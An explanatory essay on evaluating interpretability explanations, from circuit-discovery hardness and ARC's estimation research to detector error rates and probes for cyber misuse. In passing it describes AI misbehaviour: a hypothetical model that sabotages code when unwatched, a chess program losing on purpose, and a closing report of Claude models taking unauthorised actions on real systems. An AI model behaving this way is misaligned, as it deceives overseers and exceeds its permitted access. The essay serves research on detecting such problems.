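One possible way to choose between the explanations is to always take the smallest circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find such a circuit in MLPs, which are also part of transformers.

Suppose someone wants a circuit of at most 50 neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. One run is enough to check a proposed circuit, but finding one is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), because even checking a proposed circuit may require searching through all the inputs.

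Finding the smallest circuit that works is hard even for shallow networks. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. Counting the circuits that work is also intractable, so a researcher who has found one usually can't tell how many alternatives exist. Méloux and colleagues could count them only because their networks were tiny.

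These worst-case results show that any efficient method will fail on some networks, but not that trained networks are among them. Programs called SAT solvers often solve large practical cases of other NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues show how to translate the single-input version into a form these programs accept. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way.

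Researchers can also settle for a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, but may include unnecessary ones. They can find one quickly by removing neurons one at a time until the behaviour changes, then putting the last one back. Removing neurons in a different order may lead to a different circuit, so this is a practical way to find an explanation but doesn't show that it is the only one.

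### When it is harmless to have several explanations

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that if an explanation lets people predict and control a network, it may not matter that others would do so equally well. This is right when the surviving explanations lead to the same answer to every question anyone needs to ask. For example, the clock and the pizza produce the same output for all 3,481 pairs of numbers from 0 to 58, so someone who only wants to predict the network's output can use either.

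The clock and pizza explanations predict the same output for every input, but they give different predictions about what happens when someone modifies the network. Suppose an engineer stores the weights less precisely to save memory, which adds small errors to the activations. The pizza algorithm should fail first on nearly opposite numbers, where its signal is weakest, while the clock algorithm has no such weak spot.

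For most tasks, researchers can't test every input either. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. The first rule is that a valid string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The second adds that they must be properly nested, with each closing parenthesis coming after the opening one it matches. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither.

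All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, so more tests on such strings would not have revealed which rule a model had learned. The researchers then tried strings like "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is not properly nested. Some models accepted nearly all of these strings and others rejected nearly all. Someone who thought the two rules were equivalent and used one to predict a model's answers would have been wrong about nearly all of these strings or almost none, depending on the model.

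A third group followed neither rule on the new strings and classified them by the first symbol alone. These models couldn't have used this shortcut on ordinary strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut came from a circuit left over from early training, which the models had learned to suppress on familiar inputs but not on new ones.

Attention patterns on ordinary strings often indicated which rule a model would follow on new ones. Ablation was less reliable, because removing an attention head often had quite different effects on ordinary and new strings. Some heads whose patterns suggested the nesting rule made the model less likely to follow it.

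## Testing an explanation by what it lets us prove or predict

Someone who knew which rule each of Li and colleagues' parentheses models had learned could have predicted that model's answers to untested strings. This suggests grading an explanation by how much it lets people infer about a network's behaviour without running the network on every input. The strictest version of this test requires them to prove what they infer.

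### Understanding shortens a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal, Chan et al., 2024) studied a small transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, trained to output the largest number in a list. The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, which would guarantee that the model is right on at least a given share of possible inputs.

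Two ways of proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy require no understanding of how the model works. One is to run the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but can take a very long time. For example, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs if each is a list of four numbers from 0 to 63. The other is to note that accuracy is always at least 0%, which makes for a short proof but a useless bound.

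An explanation makes it possible to write proofs between these extremes. Suppose the attention head gives most of its weight to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A proof could then check how the head ranks each pair of numbers, and there are only 4,096 pairs. It would also need to bound how much the other numbers in the list can interfere.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers turn an explanation E of a model with weights θ into a checking program V that always satisfies

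V(θ, E) ≤ true accuracy of the model.

They then grade the explanation on how close V comes to the true accuracy and how little computation V needs. The advantage over ablation scores is that a proof has to allow for the worst that anything outside the explanation could do. A circuit that omits something important can still get a high ablation score, but in a proof the omission loosens the bound and can't make it false.

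Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding led to shorter proofs, and that tighter bounds indicated more faithful explanations. But they couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head copies to the output. They also learned nothing fundamentally new about the model from the proofs.

### Small errors add up

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation usually leaves out many small interactions between parts of a network, and a proof must hold even if they all combine in the most harmful way.

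Suppose the right answer leads by 2 points and the explanation leaves out 100 interactions, each of which could raise or lower that lead by 0.05. A proof that relies on this explanation has to allow for the worst case, in which they lower the lead by 5, so it can't show that the model is right. If the interactions' directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and typically change the lead by only about 0.5, so the model would almost always be right.

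The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported this work but considers proofs about large networks unworkable. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* observes that proving something has no structure is generally hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although that is the natural guess if you treat the digits as random.

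ARC wants explanations of networks to permit this kind of guess. A heuristic explanation is based on all the structure found so far and the assumption that there is no more, so its conclusion can change if someone finds more. For the transformer that Gross and colleagues studied, ARC's heuristic estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did. But a heuristic estimate can be wrong, and it comes with no bound on its error.

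### Counting surprise

Without a proof, researchers need another way to tell a good explanation from a convenient one. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures both what an explanation had to check and what it leaves unexplained, in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

A yes-or-no check whose outcomes are equally likely counts as one bit. ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed into two halves of the circuit, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

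| What someone has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, we have to treat each of the 256 outputs as a separate coin toss that happened to come up TRUE. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so once we notice that the final gate is an OR, we need only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, to account for each output. The explanation in the last row accounts for every output completely, because one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other, so one input to the final OR gate is always TRUE.

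The third row used 15 more bits than the second but reduced the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Its value became clear only after someone found the rest of the pattern. Partial understanding can therefore be real progress even when it barely improves this score.

The score also gives ARC a definition of full understanding. Training selects a model from a vast number of possible ones. If only one in 2ᵏ candidates would perform as well, finding it took about k bits of optimisation. ARC considers a model fully understood when

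total surprise ≤ bits of optimisation used to select the model.

At that point, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Under this definition, a lookup table is a good explanation of a model that has only memorised facts, as long as nobody can find an explanation with a lower total.

### A model with ten weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 weights, which ARC published as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. The family ARC has studied most finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These models are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a short list of activations, h:

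new h = ReLU(W × old h + v × next number).

After the last number, another table of weights turns h into a score for each position.

The smallest model in this family has two neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC also built a version by hand that is always right. Its first neuron computes x₁ − x₀ and its second computes x₀ − x₁, and ReLU sets the negative one to zero. Given 3 and 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0, which gives the first position a score of 2 and the second a score of −2, so the network picks the first number as the smaller.

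The trained model is slightly less tidy, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs. If we plot each pair of inputs as a point on a plane, the ReLUs divide the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the second position's score minus the first's is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. The result should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. In four wedges, it has the right sign as long as the right one of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The other two wedges contain the line where x₀ equals x₁, so there the model is always right only if a₀ and a₁ are exactly equal. In the trained model, they agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

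ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten weights, and for whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four easier wedges
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits, and almost nothing remains to be explained. ARC also predicted the error rate from the mismatch between a₀ and a₁. The mismatch tilts the boundary between the model's two answers slightly away from the correct line, and the model errs in the gap between them, which covers one part in 2π × 2¹¹ of the plane, or about one in 13,000. This took a handful of calculations, whereas measuring the error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

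ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the model, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. But nobody has counted how many ten-weight models would do as well, so the match is unconfirmed. The criterion is a precise formula, but applying it even to a network this small takes some judgement about which checks should add to the bit count.

### Where the method stops working

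ARC essentially checked every wedge. That is acceptable for six wedges, but the number of regions grows exponentially as a network processes more steps. Checking them all would soon take more bits than storing the weights, so the explanation would fail ARC's own test.

The next model has four neurons and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to cover several regions with one calculation, which reduced the number of checks. Its estimate of the model's accuracy was roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands this model. The analysis also led to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy.

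The third model has 16 neurons and 432 weights, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. Checking regions is hopeless here, so ARC looked for features, as interpretability researchers usually do, and found some good ones. One neuron approximately stores the largest number so far, not counting the latest (or zero, if all of them are negative). Another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. After the model reads 2, 7 and 9, for instance, these neurons are at about 7 and 2. Three more neurons track similar maxima, two of which leave out one of the earlier numbers.

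ARC extended this idea to a hand-built model that stores the maximum of the list with each number left out in turn. It is right 99% of the time, but ARC still doesn't consider the trained model understood, for three reasons:

- The other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and nobody has explained them.
- The hand-built model uses 22 neurons, and ARC can't match most of the trained model's 16 neurons to any of them.
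- The descriptions are approximate. The errors grow for the more complex neurons, and the analysis doesn't account for them.

As a result, ARC can't calculate the model's 95.3% accuracy from what it knows. Many published circuits likewise contain plausible features, supported by evidence, but no calculation that derives the model's performance from them. ARC's analysis would get credit on measures of coverage for describing five of 16 neurons, but by ARC's test it doesn't yet explain the model's accuracy.

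ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this model's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as sampling does. It suggests testing each method on many copies of the model, each with random noise added to its weights, so that a method can't succeed through a lucky guess.

The problem still appeared to be open in August 2026, when Paul Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was rejoining as executive director (Christiano, 2026). He wrote in the comments that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. A commenter replied that a private tool called ATLAS had already computed the 432-weight model's accuracy as 0.953019, exactly the sampled figure.

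The exact match is a reason for doubt. An accuracy near 95% estimated from a million runs has a random error of about 0.0002, so an independent calculation would be very unlikely to match it to six decimal places. ATLAS may have sorted the mistakes in a set of sampled runs into types and added them up again, which would always give the same total. ARC's challenge also requires comparing the method's error and computation with those of sampling, which the comment doesn't do.

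### The matching sampling principle

ARC now uses surprise accounting less than a simpler test, which is whether an estimate based on a network's structure can be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. ARC's matching sampling principle is the belief that this is always possible, given a suitable explanation.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* states it roughly as follows. For every kind of network, there is an estimating algorithm, and for every particular network of that kind, there is an explanation not much longer than the list of its weights. Given the weights, the explanation and a tolerance ε, the algorithm satisfies

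running time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time to run the network once

(estimate − true average output)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output.

For example, with ε = 0.01, the algorithm may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its squared error must be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance. Averaging 10,000 random runs gives the same expected squared error.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, a context c, and requires the estimates to be accurate on average over random contexts. A short explanation can't list the answers for every context.

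The estimate must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this term, but uses it to mean that the algorithm deduces the answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose an uninformative explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the algorithm then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic one would count those 100 outputs and still assume an average of 0 for all other inputs, because nothing in the explanation indicates that the other inputs behave like the 100 it tried.

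The rule means that a good estimate can come only from a good explanation. It may seem perverse, especially if the network really does always output 1, but ARC argues that there must then be a short reason for that output, which the explanation should include.

The principle is plausible because sampling can detect only patterns that exist, and an explanation should be able to describe them. Suppose a network with 100 true-or-false inputs outputs 1 on 49% of input combinations, when a simple analysis predicts 50%. The reason may be that only the first ten inputs matter. The explanation can include this fact, and the algorithm can then check all 1,024 combinations of those ten. The network may output slightly fewer 1s than 0s on these combinations by chance, which doesn't need explaining.

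### Three one-in-a-million events

Structure helps most with rare events. ARC imagines a program that flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

We would need about 10¹⁸ sampled runs to see this happen once, which is too many to carry out. Someone who knows about the three conditions can instead estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total. The estimate would be rough, because each condition would come up only about once in its million runs.

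This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If the second and third always hold whenever the first does, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Sampling each condition separately would not reveal the error. Such an estimate is therefore useful for safety only if the explanation has captured every important connection between the conditions, since the worst failures may be too rare to test for.

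### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's best result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte, Winer et al., May 2026) studies how to estimate a network's average output without running it. The networks consist only of MLP layers, with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

The method, cumulant propagation, keeps track of statistics that describe all possible inputs at once. The simplest are the mean of each neuron and the covariance of each pair. Third-order cumulants describe how lopsided the distribution of values is, including relationships among three neurons, and there are higher orders too. The calculation goes through the network layer by layer:

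1. The input's distribution is known, so its statistics are too.
2. Multiplying by a table of weights changes the statistics in a simple way. For example, each new mean is a weighted sum of the old ones.
3. Formulas give the approximate effect of ReLU. If a value is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, for instance, its mean after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.
4. After the last layer, the mean is the estimate.

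The calculation is approximate because there are too many higher-order statistics to keep. In a wide random network, each value is a sum of many small contributions, so its distribution is close to normal and the omitted statistics matter little.

For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling to within an error of ε takes time proportional to n²/ε². ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², making it n times faster apart from constant factors. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's methods outperformed sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But they often took longer to run, because ARC had not tried to optimise the code.

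The advantage was even greater for rare events. Sampling with N runs gives almost no information about events much rarer than one in N. With a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's method sometimes estimated, to within 30%, probabilities 100 times lower than one in N.

However, a random network has learned nothing that needs explaining, so the method does not need an explanation as an input. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights. Training can make particular higher-order statistics important, and the current method would omit them. ARC hopes to give the algorithm some kind of advice about which ones to track, but has not yet worked out how to produce that advice.

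ARC says its methods also break down as networks get deeper. The theoretical guarantee holds at any fixed depth, but only if the network is wide enough.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd began a public competition to improve on these methods. Entrants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average final activations within a limit on arithmetic operations. AIcrowd scored them by multiplying their squared error by the share of the limit they used, counting any share below a set minimum as that minimum. ARC allowed any approach, including sampling, but strongly expected the best algorithms to be mechanistic.

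The warm-up networks had eight layers of 256 neurons. Phase 1 kept the width but increased the depth to 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best Phase 1 methods were mostly variations on sampling.

Many entrants spread their inputs evenly over all directions, often in opposite pairs, so that errors would cancel out, rather than choosing them purely at random. Team Puffi entered both a mechanistic method and one based on evenly spread inputs. The mechanistic entry, described in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶. The other, from *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about 18 times better.

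jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the entrants' reports and gives some evidence about what went wrong. One entrant, trim_qewas, replaced the estimated statistics inside a mechanistic method with their true values. With the true mean and covariance at every layer, the method would have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. Adding the true lopsidedness of each neuron and a fourth-order statistic would have brought this to 0.8 × 10⁻⁸, better than the top score of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ that remained after two anomalous entries disappeared from the leaderboard. The right statistics would therefore have been enough to win. The difficulty was in calculating them, because most of the error at each layer came from earlier layers.

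jamesrahenry also compared a simple mechanistic method with plain sampling at different widths and depths. At a width of 64, sampling was already better at 24 layers. At a width of 1,024, the mechanistic method was still competitive at about 48. The Phase 1 networks were close to the break-even point, which may explain why cleverly chosen samples did so well on them.

AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to help methods like ARC's. This worked. 504aldo, an entrant ranked about tenth in September, reported in *Everything we tried* that cumulant propagation scored about 200 times better than pure sampling. These scores are from the public leaderboard, and the final ranking depends on a separate test with unseen networks. No final results for either phase appear to have been published by early December.

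504aldo's method also shows how hard it can be to keep an estimate purely mechanistic. ARC's original algorithm for third-order statistics would have needed 3.7 times the permitted arithmetic, so 504aldo found ways to approximate it with less. One of these sets most of the fourth-order statistics to a multiple of the covariances. This roughly halved the error, but the multiples come from fitting eight example networks, and nobody knows why the relationship holds. A mechanistic method is supposed to avoid relying on patterns found in examples.

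Together, the two phases support ARC's claim about wide networks and its warning about deep ones. They provide no evidence about trained networks, because every network in the contest had random weights.

### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that the plan depends mainly on two bets. The first, which he considers very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which for a neural network means training it. He gives the second bet less than even odds.

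Christiano bases the first bet on the record of mathematics and physics, where people have eventually found a reason for essentially every surprising pattern, such as simulated billiard balls collecting on one side of the table. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle". Neural networks are the obvious exception. Nobody can calculate from GPT-5.6's weights how often it solves a certain kind of maths problem, although anyone can measure the rate. Christiano thinks neural networks differ from the earlier cases only in their complexity.

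The record is a good reason to take the bet seriously, but it may be biased, because people remember the puzzles they solved and tend to study those they have some hope of solving. The bet is also hard to refute, because whenever someone fails to explain a network's behaviour, a believer can reply that the explanation exists but nobody has found it yet.

The second bet is easier to test, and it matters more in practice, since an explanation that nobody can find is useless. ARC's version of the matching sampling principle for this case adds an explaining algorithm that runs alongside training. The algorithm has access to every training step and builds the explanation gradually, taking roughly as long as training does. If this works, producing a model and its explanation would take about twice as much computation as producing the model alone.

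Christiano argues that mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, finds much more complex phenomena, so perhaps it can find their explanations too. The 432-weight model is evidence against this so far, because ARC's researchers have put substantial effort into explaining it without success, even though such a small model takes little compute to train. They worked mostly by hand, though, and Christiano is betting on an automated search that doesn't exist yet.

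A commenter on Christiano's post said that the plan sounded like a bet on P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The reply, which seems right, was that the plan may well fail but has little to do with that conjecture. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding the smallest circuit is intractable in the worst case, but ARC doesn't need the smallest explanation, and its explaining algorithm can follow the training that produced the network. The worst-case result therefore doesn't rule out the plan, though that isn't a reason to expect it to succeed.

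Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include automatically explaining models trained on real-world data well enough to answer questions that sampling can't. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

### Explanations that nobody can read

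Even if both bets succeed, people may not be able to read the explanations, which could be as large as the networks themselves. ARC accepts this and says "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach.

One commenter asked what such an explanation of a chess program would look like. Christiano replied that it should let us estimate how often the program would beat another program from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. The explanation wouldn't teach anyone chess. If the program sometimes lost on purpose, its estimated chance of winning would fall in those games, but the explanation would never include a statement that the program wasn't trying.

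People could therefore learn about a model only by asking questions with numerical answers. That is enough for someone who can define the outcome they are worried about, such as losing a game of chess. Another commenter objected that the most important questions aren't like this. Whether a model has served someone well depends on what the person meant, what they knew and how the action affected others, and none of this is in the weights. Christiano replied that ARC is starting with questions that have precise definitions. He has some ideas about the others but says they are far from complete.

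People would also have to trust explanations they can't check. ARC doesn't require the estimating algorithm to verify that an explanation is true, and says verification could multiply the computation by the number of weights. Instead, ARC would rely on a guarantee that the explaining algorithm is accurate on average over the randomness in training. For a model with a trillion weights, that guarantee might be the only part of the argument a person could read.

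## What reliably detecting most problems would require

ARC's explanations could at best answer questions about outcomes that someone has already defined in numbers. Most people who want to look inside a model have the more practical aim of finding out whether anything is wrong with it. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He didn't define those terms, and whether the company meets the goal depends on what they mean.

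### The 2027 goal and the longer bet

In the same essay, Amodei gives a personal forecast that is slower than the company's 2027 target. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), interpretability will be an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He wanted progress to be faster than this because he thought extremely capable AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

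These claims are easy to confuse with each other and with full understanding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* presents Amodei's bet about diagnosing problems as a projection by AI companies of when they will "reliably understand model internals". Read strictly, "by 2027" gives Anthropic until the end of December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from full understanding toward nearer-term safety uses.

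Amodei's list of what a scan should find includes tendencies to lie or seek power, flaws that allow jailbreaks, and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. These are very different targets, since a tendency to lie is a disposition of the model, a jailbreak flaw is a gap in its response to particular inputs, and a cognitive weakness may not be a fault at all. Many detectors in use today have another target, harmful requests from users.

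Showing that a method detects most of a model's flaws requires knowing how many flaws there are. Suppose a model has ten. Nine make it flatter users or get dates wrong, and the tenth makes it sabotage code when its input suggests that nobody is watching. A team that finds the first nine has found 90% of the flaws but missed the most harmful one. Weighting flaws by harm would fix this, but the total would still include flaws that nobody knows about.

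Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two samples and counting how many fish appear in both. Auditors could estimate the number of flaws in a network in a similar way. If one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20, of which the teams have found 16. But the estimate assumes that the teams searched independently and that every flaw was equally easy to find. Two teams with the same tools will tend to miss the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low.

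Detecting a problem is much easier for an investigator who knows what to look for than for one who doesn't, and a monitor that reads every conversation has to work without any investigator. Amodei mentions an exercise in which several teams found a planted flaw, but only some of them used interpretability tools productively, so a team's success doesn't necessarily show that the tools helped.

A testable version of the goal might give a team one week to examine a new model without hints. The team would have to find at least 80% of the flaws serious enough to delay the model's release, and at most one in five of its reports could be a false alarm. Amodei's essay gives no such figures.

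### Error rates and base rates

"Reliably" needs at least two numbers, because a detector can make two kinds of mistake:

sensitivity = real problems flagged ÷ all real problems

specificity = harmless cases left unflagged ÷ all harmless cases.

A single number can mislead, because a monitor that flags everything also catches every problem. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes a medical test that detects 98% of people who are ill (its sensitivity) but also flags 84% of people who aren't (a specificity of 16%).

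How far to trust an alarm depends on the base rate, or how common problems are, as well as on the detector's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity checks 1,000 cases, 20 of which involve a real problem. It flags 18 of the 20 problems and 5% of the 980 harmless cases, which is 49 false alarms. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are real. For 90% of alarms to be real at the same sensitivity, the detector could raise only two false alarms, which would require a specificity of 99.8%.

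If 200 of the 1,000 checks involved a problem, the original detector would produce 180 real alarms and 40 false ones, so 82% of its alarms would be real. This share is higher only because problems are more common. OpenAI's monitorability score, which multiplies sensitivity by specificity, would be 0.855 in both cases, so a monitor can score high even when most of its alarms are false.

Amodei's comparison with MRI has the same difficulty. *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* (Kierans, Hentel and colleagues, 2026) reports that whole-body scans detect cancer in 1% to 2% of people without symptoms and produce incidental findings in up to 97%. One review it cites counted 17,961 abnormal findings in more than 6,000 scans, and 91% of the findings were benign. Among people with an inherited risk of cancer, the scans detect it in 5% to 10%, and doctors generally accept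 screening this group.

Finding more real disease doesn't always help either. After South Korea began screening for thyroid cancer in people without symptoms, diagnoses rose 15-fold but deaths from the disease didn't fall, because many of the cancers would never have done any harm.

A scan of a language model would produce incidental findings too. A model trained on novels and news reports has to represent lying whether or not it ever lies, so finding a feature for deception is only weak evidence that the model deceives. The medical results suggest that investigators would learn more by scanning models that have already behaved suspiciously than by scanning every model for every kind of problem.

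### The error rates of a working detector

Some of the best figures for a detector that reads activations come from Google. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The table compares two of their probes with a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read the same requests. All figures are percentages.

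| Detector | False alarms on ordinary coding requests | False alarms on harmless security questions | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks disguised in a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 1.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |

The simple probe has a sensitivity of about 86% on short attacks and less than 1% on long ones. It averages its score over every token, so a harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code hardly changes the result. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This solved the problem even though the researchers trained it only on short prompts. But a team that hadn't thought to test long prompts would have missed the problem and reported a sensitivity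 far too high for long attacks.

Because attacks are rare, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set the alarm threshold. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million requests, the selected probe would catch about 91 of 100 short attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 78 would be real.

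These probes also had a fairly clear target, but *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that the line between legitimate defensive work and forbidden attacks is often subtle. Some errors in any such table may therefore be disagreements about the right answer. When the researchers replayed a set of attacks against the paper's monitor, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the monitor flagged it by the end of the response. Attackers who could adjust to the monitor might succeed more often.

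### No misses in thirty tests

A detector that has never missed anything may simply not have had many chances to. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give a formula for small medical trials in which nobody suffers a side effect, and it applies equally well to missed problems. If a detector finds all n problems in a test, the highest miss rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

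upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a detector finds all of 30 problems, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 9.5%, because a detector that missed 9.5% of problems would still have a 5% chance of finding 30 in a row (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). A detector would have to find 299 in a row to bring the limit down to 1%.

The formula assumes independent tests. Thirty prompts that all trigger the same flaw count as only one test of whether the detector can find it. Thirty flaws that one team planted with the same training method are better, but they may share a trait that makes them all easy to find. The formula also doesn't apply to problems unlike those in the test, as the simple probe's results on long prompts show.

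### Finding a problem and ruling one out

One confirmed case is enough to show that a model has a problem, even if the method that found it was crude. To rule out a problem, investigators have to account for everything their search could have missed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was, how many cases it covered and for how long.

How much a clean result should reassure people depends on how likely a problem seemed beforehand. In the example with 1,000 checks, 933 raise no alarm and two of those miss a problem, so a clean result lowers the chance of a problem from 2% to about 0.2%. If the chance had started at 30%, the same result would lower it to about 4%. Ruling out a long list of problems is harder than ruling out one. If each of 50 unrelated problems has a 1% chance of having escaped detection, the chance that at least one has is about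 40%.

How much of the model and its possible inputs a search must cover depends on which of these tasks it is for and whether anyone anticipated the problem.

| Task | Inputs to cover | Internals to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Find a known type of problem | A few that set it off | One pattern of activations that accompanies it |
| Find an unforeseen type | A wide enough variety to set it off by luck | Descriptions of many parts, read by someone who doesn't know what to look for |
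| Rule out a known type | Every situation where it could occur, or a general argument about them | Every route by which the model could produce it |
| Rule out unforeseen types | All possible inputs | The whole model, including interactions between its parts |

Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet were at most about 3% of the total. That could easily be enough for the first task, but it is far too few for the last.

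Probes and dictionaries also analyze activations only on the prompts that somebody runs, so they can miss problems that other prompts would trigger. If a model misbehaves only after a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 random prompts has about a 99% chance of missing the trigger. Even a perfect reading of every activation in that test might then show nothing wrong.

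Detectors that learn from labelled examples have more trouble with unforeseen problems. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes a probe for security flaws in computer code. The researchers tested it on types of flaw absent from its training data, using pairs of functions, one flawed and one repaired. The probe scored the flawed function higher in 61% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The model's own written verdicts were right about both functions in only 1% to 13% of pairs. The probe does detect a real signal, but ranking functions within a pair doesn't show that it could reliably flag a single flawed function, and the researchers haven't yet set a threshold for doing so.

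Knowing about a type of problem may not be enough to prevent harm. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the actions to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in documents published with earlier models, but had not foreseen where they would appear or how serious they would be.

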